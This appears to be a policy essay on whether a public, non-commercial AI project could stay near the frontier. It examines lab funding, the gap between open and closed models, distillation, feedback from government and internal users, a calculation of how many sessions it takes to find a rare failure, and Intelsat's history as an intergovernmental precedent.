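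The closest current equivalent is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024 to develop superintelligence without selling products along the way. It had raised about $2 billion from venture capital firms when Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The stake cost $5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within a year, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

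SSI's fundraising shows that some investors will wait years for revenue if they trust the researchers enough. Whether the plan works is still unknown, because outsiders have had no model to test. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) suggested that a first product might be close, so even SSI may not stay out of the market for long. The $7 billion it has raised would have covered less than five months of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026.

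### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek is the strongest example for a developer that wants to do without sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside investment until June 2026. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* cites figures from The Information that imply DeepSeek earned only about $7 million in 2025. It lost 935 million yuan that year, so its costs were about $145 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in 11 days of early 2025. The accounts may leave out computers that High-Flyer had already bought, but even a much larger figure would be small by American standards.

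DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. The figure became famous after the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Many people compared it with American companies' entire budgets, although it excluded staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

Moonshot and Z.ai also came within several months of the frontier before they had much revenue, but both companies and DeepSeek now have substantial revenue. Moonshot's annualized revenue rose from $300 million in June 2026 to over $1 billion in August, and Z.ai's reached $1.6 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). DeepSeek's reached $1 billion, helped by a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

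They have also raised far more capital. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside round (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Four months later it raised another $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic, OpenAI*, and it has begun to spend more on data centres. DeepSeek would hardly need $22 billion if it expected to keep up on $145 million a year. Moonshot had raised over $5.5 billion by September, including money from state-owned China Mobile (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, 2026).

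Sales also strained Moonshot's supply of compute. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers so that existing customers would have enough (LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*).

### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, some commentators concluded that the American lead was over. Axios made the claim in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, called K3 "largely on a par with the best American models". This fit his view, which he has argued since 2023, that AI companies have no lasting technical advantage. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks".

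Moonshot itself said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says he thinks K3 was at least four months behind, and his best guess is six. He objects that Axios relied on Chatbot Arena alone, and he suspects that K3 does better on published tests than in ordinary work.

Test results support parts of both views. K3 ranked first among models at building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second to Fable 5 on realistic office tasks, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

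Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's ability to attack computers in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for capability, but ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

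K3 had therefore caught up in some kinds of work, but the claim of general parity was wrong. Months earlier, Lambert (2026) had noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off the same discussion about whether open models have caught up. A follower looks closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model, and the gap then grows until its next release.

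### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the best open models now come from Chinese companies with much less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic, so how far open models lag behind the frontier is a useful proxy for how far developers with less revenue do. The main estimates of this lag differ by several months.

| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
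| Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open models, narrow computer-security tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models, computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI and the third from CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre. The fourth comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the top open model.

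The higher estimates are probably more accurate for difficult work. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones that developers couldn't prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. Comparing release dates also makes the gap look smaller than it is. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, whereas DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable.

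The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Zvi points out that progress has sped up, so a model four months behind in 2026 may be about as far behind in ability as one that was six months behind a year earlier.

### Copying the leaders

Poorer developers may depend on richer ones for some of their progress. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model needs much less training to imitate these answers than to find good solutions on its own.

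Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collected evidence on how well distillation works. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a hard school mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% and 33.8% on the same tests. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold.

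The necessary data is cheap. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Claude. That many tokens would cost $1.5 million at $15 per million, the price Moonshot charges for K3's answers.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. In September it accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as its own and probably training on them. Moonshot disputes that distillation explains K3's performance, but had not publicly answered the September accusation when NDTV Profit reported it. Some American officials also suspect Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. If they are right, it may have had more compute than outsiders assume.

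K3's uneven abilities fit the allegation fairly well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at attacking computers, since Claude often refuses such requests and so gives few answers to copy. But this evidence is indirect, and K3 may just be worse at long and difficult tasks. Zvi thinks distillation clearly played a part but was clearly not close to the whole explanation. Moonshot also published its own new methods, which it says made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

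Developers behind the frontier can copy the leaders' ideas as well as their models' answers. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, because it takes months to work out and train a copy, and the richer companies read the poorer ones' papers too. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything.

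A public project could freely use published methods. Distillation would be harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and a government could hardly break those terms in secret. It might buy permission, but the companies would have little reason to sell it to a serious competitor.

### Why the public models are further back

BLOOM's developers had far too little compute to reach the frontier. More than a thousand researchers worked on it in BigScience, a project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. They trained it for about three and a half months on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth around €3 million. When BLOOM came out in July 2022, GPT-3 was already two years old, yet BLOOM did somewhat worse than it in a broad Stanford comparison. GPT-4 finished training a month after BLOOM's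 release, with about 50 times as much compute.

A lack of compute for the final training run doesn't explain Apertus's weaker performance, however. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, using about 50% more compute than DeepSeek used for V3.2. Apertus scored roughly 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, about the same as GPT-3.5 in 2022 and well below GPT-4's 86%.

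Its developers' aims account for much of this. They wanted a model whose training data and methods anyone could inspect, so they left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including pages collected before the objection. They covered more than 1,000 languages, and they didn't train the first release to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek concentrated on mathematics and programming. It also used a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, which gives the model more capacity for the same amount of computation.

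Olmo 3 shows how much developers can do on a small budget when they care more about capability. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, publishes the data and code behind its models so that other researchers can study them. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, partly through distillation. Ai2 reported about 77% on the mathematics competition, close to R1's result ten months earlier, but only about 58% on the science questions.

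Abu Dhabi's record is harder to explain by a lack of money. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the emirate's government funds, trained Falcon 180B with almost as much compute as DeepSeek later used for R1. The institute rated the model's performance between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is probably the closest any publicly funded developer has come to the frontier. The institute then turned to smaller models that run on cheaper hardware, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters. American export controls made it harder for the emirate to buy chips, but the institute also seems to have decided that small models were more useful. A second Abu Dhabi institute, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's published Qwen weights in 2025. It later trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, using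 roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A lack of users seems to matter less than any of this. DeepSeek trained R1 before its app became popular, and Ai2 could use the WildChat conversations, which its researchers had helped gather. Pay may matter more, though less than critics of public AI often assume. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher's salary is about $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A well-funded public laboratory could match DeepSeek's salaries.

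No public developer in the table tried to build the world's most capable model with a budget large enough for the task. Their results are therefore poor evidence that such an attempt would fail, although it is discouraging that no government has paid for one.

### Starting near the frontier and staying there

A public project could start no more than a year behind the frontier, at very little cost, by downloading an open model such as K3 or GLM-5.3 and training it further. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that host it commercially and earn more than $20 million a year, but this wouldn't affect a project that sold nothing. The project would have to check the model for hidden faults and political bias, and many governments would be reluctant to build on a Chinese model.

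A public project could follow the frontier at a distance for much less than the leaders spend. Kimi K2.5 used only about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and is far more capable, because developers have learned to use compute much more efficiently. DeepSeek stayed within about eight months of the frontier through 2025 with almost no revenue. A government willing to spend a few hundred million dollars a year might have done the same if it had hired equally good people.

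But this depends on what other companies and governments decide. Meta has backed away from open models, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is doing so too. Chinese regulators have opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. If the leading American companies also stopped selling their best models, a follower would have fewer model answers to learn from and would know less about what was possible.

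Staying at the frontier has required far more compute than coming close to it. xAI reached the top of Chatbot Arena in February 2025 while its sales were still small, but its investors had paid for one of the largest data centres in the world. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took 500 × 10²⁴ operations, about 24 times as many as GPT-4 and more than 80 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Google has stayed near the top mainly by relying on its advertising income. So a developer can do without AI sales for years if someone keeps paying for compute on this scale. If AI models start to do much of the research at the companies that build them, as Epoch AI expects within a few years, a project with fewer chips would probably fall behind faster than DeepSeek has.

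## Could government, scientific and internal use replace the missing feedback?

A public project that sells nothing can still have users. Governments employ millions of people who write reports, check contracts and maintain software, and many of them already use AI at work. Scientists and the project's own engineers could use its models too. These people could probably find most of the failures that matter in a model for research and office work, but they would miss much of what the public wants from an everyday assistant.

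### Who already uses AI in government

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI portal, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By the time the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million staff had used the portal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. In September the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal doesn't include Claude because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

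It is harder to tell how much people use the portal. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, about 44 each in five and a half months, or two a week. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, claimed in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop (2026)), but at even one prompt a day each, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days. Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever tried the portal.

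The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, launched USAi for civilian agencies in August 2025. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi 2026). USAi gives agencies a safe place to try the leading companies' models, and MeriTalk quotes GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, as saying that it is not meant to compete with industry. GSA recently began charging for USAi and wants agencies to move from small pilots to everyday work (FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

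Other governments have fewer potential users. Even if everyone took part, Britain's civil service would supply only about 550,000 users and Singapore's public service about 150,000. Both governments also rely on American models. Britain's Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Singapore's Pair, a chat assistant built by a government software team, uses American models too. France keeps more control because its digital directorate runs Albert, which gives ministries access to open models on state-controlled computers. The directorate made early versions of Albert by training Meta's open Llama models further, and it has also tested an assistant built on models from the French company Mistral.

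The 17 US national laboratories behind the Genesis Mission have about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The laboratories also use models from private companies. Los Alamos put an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers in 2025 and shared it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Livermore offered Claude to about 10,000 staff that year, but in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

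### Where the feedback goes

The companies that supply these models learn less from government use than one might expect. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that data from the portal will stay inside the government's systems and that OpenAI won't use it to train or improve its public or commercial models. This closely matches an April 2025 White House instruction that agencies forbid such training on non-public government data unless the agency explicitly consents. A public project that built models only for government might fall outside that ban, and it would be more likely than a company to get consent.

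On USAi, the feedback goes to the government. Whitman calls user data one of the most valuable things the platform produces and says agencies get full access to it (Nextgov's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026)). GSA says a team studied usage data, surveys and interviews to decide what to improve in USAi's chat tool. CAISI, the government testing centre, has agreed to help evaluate people's work on the platform and to develop ways of measuring AI systems after agencies start using them (Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The US government therefore already collects the kind of feedback a developer needs. It can use this to improve the chat tool, but it can't retrain the companies' models as a public project could retrain its own.

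Secrecy would still limit the feedback a developer could collect. GenAI.mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants to extend it to higher classification levels (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). Classified material is kept on separate networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. A developer can bring a finished model onto these networks, but it can't take transcripts out until an official has reviewed them, and most of its engineers may lack the clearance to read them.

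Removing the secret documents from a transcript may not make it safe. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security software, gives the example of an AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. The system could work out which units are likely to have problems in the next 60 days, even though no single document contains that assessment. A model trained on transcripts containing such assessments might repeat them to someone without clearance, so the government might have to classify the whole model.

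Records rules are less of an obstacle. American agencies must keep many prompts and answers as official records, sometimes for years, and may have to release them to the public on request. The rules don't forbid training on these records, but someone has to decide who may hold each copy and for how long. Privacy law adds limits when a record concerns a citizen.

A public project could partly solve this by placing security-cleared engineers inside the secure network. When they found a failure, they could write a fictional, unclassified task that caused the same mistake and take only that task back to the developers. This would be slow, but OpenAI used only about 13,000 example answers to start training InstructGPT, so a few thousand well-made tasks could be quite useful.

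### Memos, cyber defence and laboratory work

Much of what government staff do with AI is ordinary office work. Early users of GenAI.mil praised it for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Someone familiar with how OpenAI's tools are used told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Feedback on these tasks would help a project build a good office assistant, but probably wouldn't make its models much better at science or difficult programming.

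Some government work is far more demanding. Ryan Hetrick, an Army captain, leads a task force that builds AI tools alongside the soldiers who will use them. He told an industry conference in November that one agent, built at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk). These are the task force's own figures, and nobody seems to have checked them independently. But a team that works beside its users can see where a tool fails, while a company with millions of customers has to infer this from ratings and rephrased questions.

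Expert work also tends to produce results that someone can check. In June the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil (CDAO (2026)). A reviewer can check an answer about policy against the document itself. A physicist can rerun a calculation, and a chemist can make the material that a model recommended. Such checks give a more reliable reward signal than a user's thumbs-up, though a laboratory test can take months.

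Feedback from government users would leave large gaps. By mid-2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. Few civil servants will ask an office assistant about a sick child or a quarrel with a landlord, and none will ask it to do a small café's accounts. Also, most Pentagon staff write in English. An international project would cover more languages, since the EU alone has 24 official ones, but it would still get little feedback from speakers of most of the world's languages.

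### How many sessions does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of its sessions, where a session is one conversation or one task. If the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is nearly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions therefore takes about 3,000 sessions to find.

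The table compares a million government users with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. It assumes one session a week for each government user, which fits GenAI.mil's early average of two prompts a week, and five for each ChatGPT user, because they each sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. This gives one million sessions a week for the government and six billion for ChatGPT.

| How often the failure happens | Sessions needed | A million government users | ChatGPT |
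|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 days | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 weeks | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 58 years | 3½ days |

A million users are enough to find all but very rare failures. A failure that happens once in a billion sessions (the bottom row) would affect these government users about once every 19 years, while ChatGPT's users would meet it six times a week. A project with few users mostly doesn't need to find failures that its users will hardly ever meet. It does need to find them if it later releases its model to the public, or if the model has so much power over something like an electricity grid that one failure could be disastrous.

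The calculation also assumes that someone notices and reports the failure. If people reported only 1 in 100 failures, the government would need 30 weeks instead of 2 days to learn of one that happens once in 100,000 sessions. But an agency can make reporting part of the job. If its staff reported half of the failures, the government would learn of this one in about 4 days, and a million such users would be as useful for finding failures as 50 million who reported 1%.

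More users don't help much if few of them do the task that goes wrong. In an invented example, a model gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions about children's medicine. If one ChatGPT session in 10,000 involves such a question, the failure happens once in a million sessions, and OpenAI would have a 95% chance of seeing it within about 5 minutes. If only one session in 10 million on a government service does, reaching the same chance would take 58 years, or almost six years with ten times as many users. But 300 testers who each asked one question about children's medicine would also have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

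The main limit on finding rare faults that can occur in any task is therefore the amount of use, while the limit on finding faults that occur only in particular tasks is the variety of use. Government use is probably less varied than the table suggests, because the sessions are not fully independent. For example, a hundred thousand people filling in the same travel form test little more than that form.

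### Developers as their own users

The project's own staff are probably the best substitute for customers. They do the kind of work the models need to get better at, they can often tell why an answer was wrong, and some of them can fix the problem. The project also owns the records of what they do.

According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported by Business Standard, the value of its staff's use of Claude at customer prices first exceeded its monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the average engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

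Anthropic calls its internal use of Claude a feedback loop because each version helps build the next. Claude runs experiments, prepares training data, tests new models and reviews code. This speeds up research and gives Claude long, difficult tasks, with people on hand who can judge the results. Business customers' conversations are excluded from training by default, so Anthropic may well get some of its best examples of such work from internal use.

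Anthropic published these figures itself while trying to sell shares. Counting internal use at list prices overstates its cost, since serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of sales in early 2026. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, as a model can easily write more code than a task needs. The figures are strong evidence that Anthropic uses Claude very heavily, but much weaker evidence of how much faster its models improve as a result.

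A public project could afford to match Anthropic's April level of use. If it had 2,000 staff at $300,000 each, it would pay them $600 million a year. Serving the same dollar amount of use would take about $90 million of compute, at 15 cents of compute per dollar of use. That is less than 1% of the yearly budget CFG proposes for a European laboratory. Anthropic's use has probably grown far beyond the April level, so keeping up with it would cost more.

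Besides money, the project would need a model good enough that its staff chose to use it. If they preferred Claude, the project would learn little about its own model and couldn't train on Claude's answers without breaking Anthropic's terms. To get a good enough model, the project could start with a strong open one and improve it. It would also have to do its own research and engineering, because if contractors did both, they would get the most useful feedback. In much of Europe, it would have to consult staff representatives before recording how employees worked. If it split its researchers into secret compartments, it would lose part of the benefit, because a model wouldn't have access to enough of the code to do long tasks.

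Private companies have this loop too, and their staff use better models. If internal use matters more than customers' feedback, a public project loses less by not selling, but it may find it harder to catch up once it falls behind. The project's founders may also want the loop to run slowly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to build more capable AI could be a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress.

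### Paid testers, volunteers and outside researchers

A project can pay testers to supply some of the variety of tasks that its staff and government users don't. Suppose each test session takes an hour and costs $50. Finding a failure that affects 1% of sessions in a particular kind of task takes about 300 sessions, or $15,000. Covering 1,000 kinds of task would cost $15 million, which a frontier project could easily afford. If the failures affected only one session in 1,000, the cost would be $150 million. Paid testing is therefore a good way to find common failures in unusual tasks, but an expensive way to find very rare ones. It also covers only the tasks that someone has thought of, and the public would bring others.

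Volunteers can help with this, because they bring their own questions. WildChat gathered its conversations this way, and the French government runs a similar service called compar:IA. Anyone can put a question to two anonymous models there and choose the better answer. By early 2026 it had gathered hundreds of thousands of prompts, mostly in French, without selling anything. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries helped produce some 200,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages for Aya, a project run by the research arm of the AI company Cohere.

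Volunteers tend to be more interested in AI and more comfortable with computers than the general public, and few will use an experimental model every day for a year. A project could correct for some of this by recruiting a panel that matches the population in age, education and language, and paying its members to use the model for ordinary tasks. Ten thousand members with five sessions a week would produce 2.6 million sessions a year, enough to find a failure that happens once in 800,000 sessions. The project could also ask every member what went wrong.

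Outside researchers would report on how well the project's models work in exchange for free access, and the project could make these reports a requirement. In February 2025 more than 1,000 scientists from nine US national laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on problems from their own fields and giving the companies feedback. A public project could arrange such a day for every new model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* suggests a longer exchange, in which drug companies would give a public European research hub their molecular data and expertise in exchange for early access to its models. The hub would learn a lot about drug discovery, but companies are unlikely to share their most valuable data unless the agreement keeps it from their competitors.

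## What happened when intergovernmental organisations sold services?

Intelsat and Inmarsat are the closest precedents for several governments building an AI model together and selling access to it. Both organisations belonged to dozens of countries and earned their money from satellite communications. Intelsat did well for about 20 years, but its members turned it into a private company in 2001, two years after Inmarsat was privatised.

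### How Intelsat raised money and shared votes

In the early 1960s the United States led the Soviet Union in communications satellites but trailed it in the rest of the space race. The US government wanted a global network quickly and worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build one that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company. The president chose three of its 15 directors. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign partner had signed up.

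The partners joined in August 1964 under interim agreements. *Competition by Private Carriers* describes the founders as 19 mostly industrialised countries that had ground stations or expected to have them soon. COMSAT managed the network and bought satellites from competing private manufacturers. Forethought notes that a member's firms got contracts in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive. The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered all the continents.

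The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat because it used international telephone lines the most, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the US share, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. A permanent treaty took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote on the board at 40%. Even a member with 40% needed three others to block a decision, since the board could act with the support of all but three of its governors. Intelsat's own staff took over management from COMSAT by 1979.

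Each country named a signatory, usually its state-owned telephone company, to invest and vote on its behalf. COMSAT was the American signatory. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), a signatory's share of the investment generally matched its share of the network's use. Intelsat measured use by what it charged each signatory over six months and recalculated the shares every March. It collected capital for satellites in proportion to these shares. Every customer paid the same rate for the same type of service. The rates had to cover running costs, depreciation and a return close to market interest rates, with an allowance for risk.

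Most Intelsat signatories earned money from telephone calls, so they could probably pay for a new satellite without waiting for a legislature to pass a budget. This would have spared Intelsat many of the delays that affect American programmes funded by yearly appropriations.

### What membership cost Britain

By 1990 Intelsat had 14 satellites, more than $1.5 billion of assets and revenue of roughly $500 million a year, according to *Lost in Space* (Hahn and Kroszner, 1990). Its return on investment had averaged more than 14% a year for 15 years. Britain's share was 13%. The table gives a rough version of the British signatory's account, on the assumptions that the whole $1.5 billion was the members' capital and that signatories paid all the charges.

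| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 13% × $1.5 billion | $195 million |
| Yearly charges for use | 13% × $500 million | $65 million |
| Yearly return | 14% × $195 million | $27.3 million |
| Charges minus return | $65 million − $27.3 million | $37.7 million |

Britain also got some of its capital back as the satellites aged and paid in more when Intelsat bought new ones. If its use had fallen to 10% of the total, the other members would have bought three percentage points of its stake for $45 million.

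Intelsat's 14% return is less impressive given that American government bonds paid about 10% a year on average over the same period. The owners were also the main customers, so if Intelsat had raised its charges by 10% and use had stayed the same, Britain would have paid $6.5 million more and received the same amount back. The telephone companies could afford high charges because callers had few alternatives. Intelsat's costs also excluded rocket development, which governments paid for separately.

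### Why the early years went well

Intelsat had almost no competition for more than a decade because its founders had agreed to build a single global network. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small. Members who wanted a separate international network had to consult Intelsat first, partly to avoid causing it "significant economic harm".

American regulators also helped, as GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) explains. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told AT&T to split its transatlantic traffic about equally between satellites and cables, and the rule lasted until 1988.

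Intelsat also had reliable customers. The telephone companies that owned it usually had a monopoly in their own countries and resold its circuits to the public, so Intelsat did not need to advertise to households or answer their complaints.

Intelsat's main product was a telephone circuit, which was much the same everywhere. A satellite link costs the same over 200 miles as over 10,000, and one satellite can reach about a third of the Earth's surface. Intelsat could design a satellite once and use it to serve many countries.

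The network grew from 150 circuits in 1965 to more than 100,000 in 1990. The yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 in the early 1980s, despite high inflation. A government-owned monopoly can evidently cut its prices when technology improves.

Hahn and Kroszner, who wanted to privatise Intelsat, thought that competition would have cut its prices further. They point out that a private business line from New York to Los Angeles, where satellite companies competed, could cost less than a third as much as one from New York to London. But the price of the London line also included what COMSAT and the foreign telephone company charged, so the comparison is weak evidence about Intelsat's own efficiency.

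Their complaint about wasted capacity is stronger. Intelsat estimated that about two-thirds of its capacity was in use, while an OECD study put it at only half. Hahn and Kroszner partly blame the uniform prices, which spread the cost of each member's mistakes across all members. For example, a member that accounted for 2% of use could ask for $50 million of capacity it didn't need and pay only $1 million.

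### How competitors got in

Several groups of countries built regional satellite systems, including Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Arab countries. The telephone companies that owned them also belonged to Intelsat, which approved these systems easily.

Private companies had a harder time. PanAmSat applied for an American licence in 1984 and launched its first satellite four years later. Intelsat more or less assumed that every circuit on a private satellite would take one away from its own network, even if the services were different. In 1989 it decided that another company, Orion, would cause it significant economic harm, and it let Orion go ahead only after the United States and Britain promised to keep the new service small. American policy also kept private satellite companies from carrying most ordinary telephone traffic until the mid-1990s.

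These defences didn't stop fibre-optic cables. Cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, according to a study that GAO cites. They also carried calls better, because a signal sent through a high-orbit satellite arrives about half a second late and can produce an echo. Intelsat's telephone business kept growing, but its market share shrank. COMSAT put its own share of the international telephone market at about 34% in 1987–88 and 25% in 1996. Intelsat's own members owned many of the cables, so they could move their calls to a cable and still earn money from them.

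The uniform-price rule made it harder for Intelsat to respond to competitors' lower prices. In an invented example, Intelsat sells 80 circuits on busy routes and 20 on quiet ones, all at $10, and earns $1,000. A cable company then offers $7 on the busy routes. If Intelsat could match that price on those routes alone, it would earn $760. Under the rule, it must either charge $7 everywhere and earn $700, or keep charging $10 and risk losing the busy routes.

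Forethought thinks this was one of the main reasons rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, since competition on their routes also lowered prices for poor countries. Hahn and Kroszner doubt that the rule helped poor countries. They cite several studies, one commissioned by Intelsat, that found no such subsidy, and they note that countries with small, cheap ground stations paid surcharges of 50% to 250%. Each account may be right about a different period, because Hahn and Kroszner were writing before cables had reached most countries.

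Intelsat was also slow. By 1996 it had 139 member countries, and its governing bodies tried to decide by consensus. Arranging a satellite contract normally took 6 to 12 months. Competitors said Intelsat could move quickly when it wanted to, and it expected to arrange one contract, for a television satellite over Asia, in three months.

Competitors objected even more to Intelsat's legal privileges. It paid no tax on its earnings and, according to the OECD, had privileges in 45 member countries, including immunity from competition law. About 71% of the signatories also decided, as regulators, whether other satellite companies could operate in their countries. PanAmSat's corporate predecessors sued COMSAT in 1989 for anticompetitive behaviour. The courts held that COMSAT was immune when it acted as a signatory, and in 1996 a judge dismissed the remaining claims for lack of evidence.

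### Privatisation and what remained

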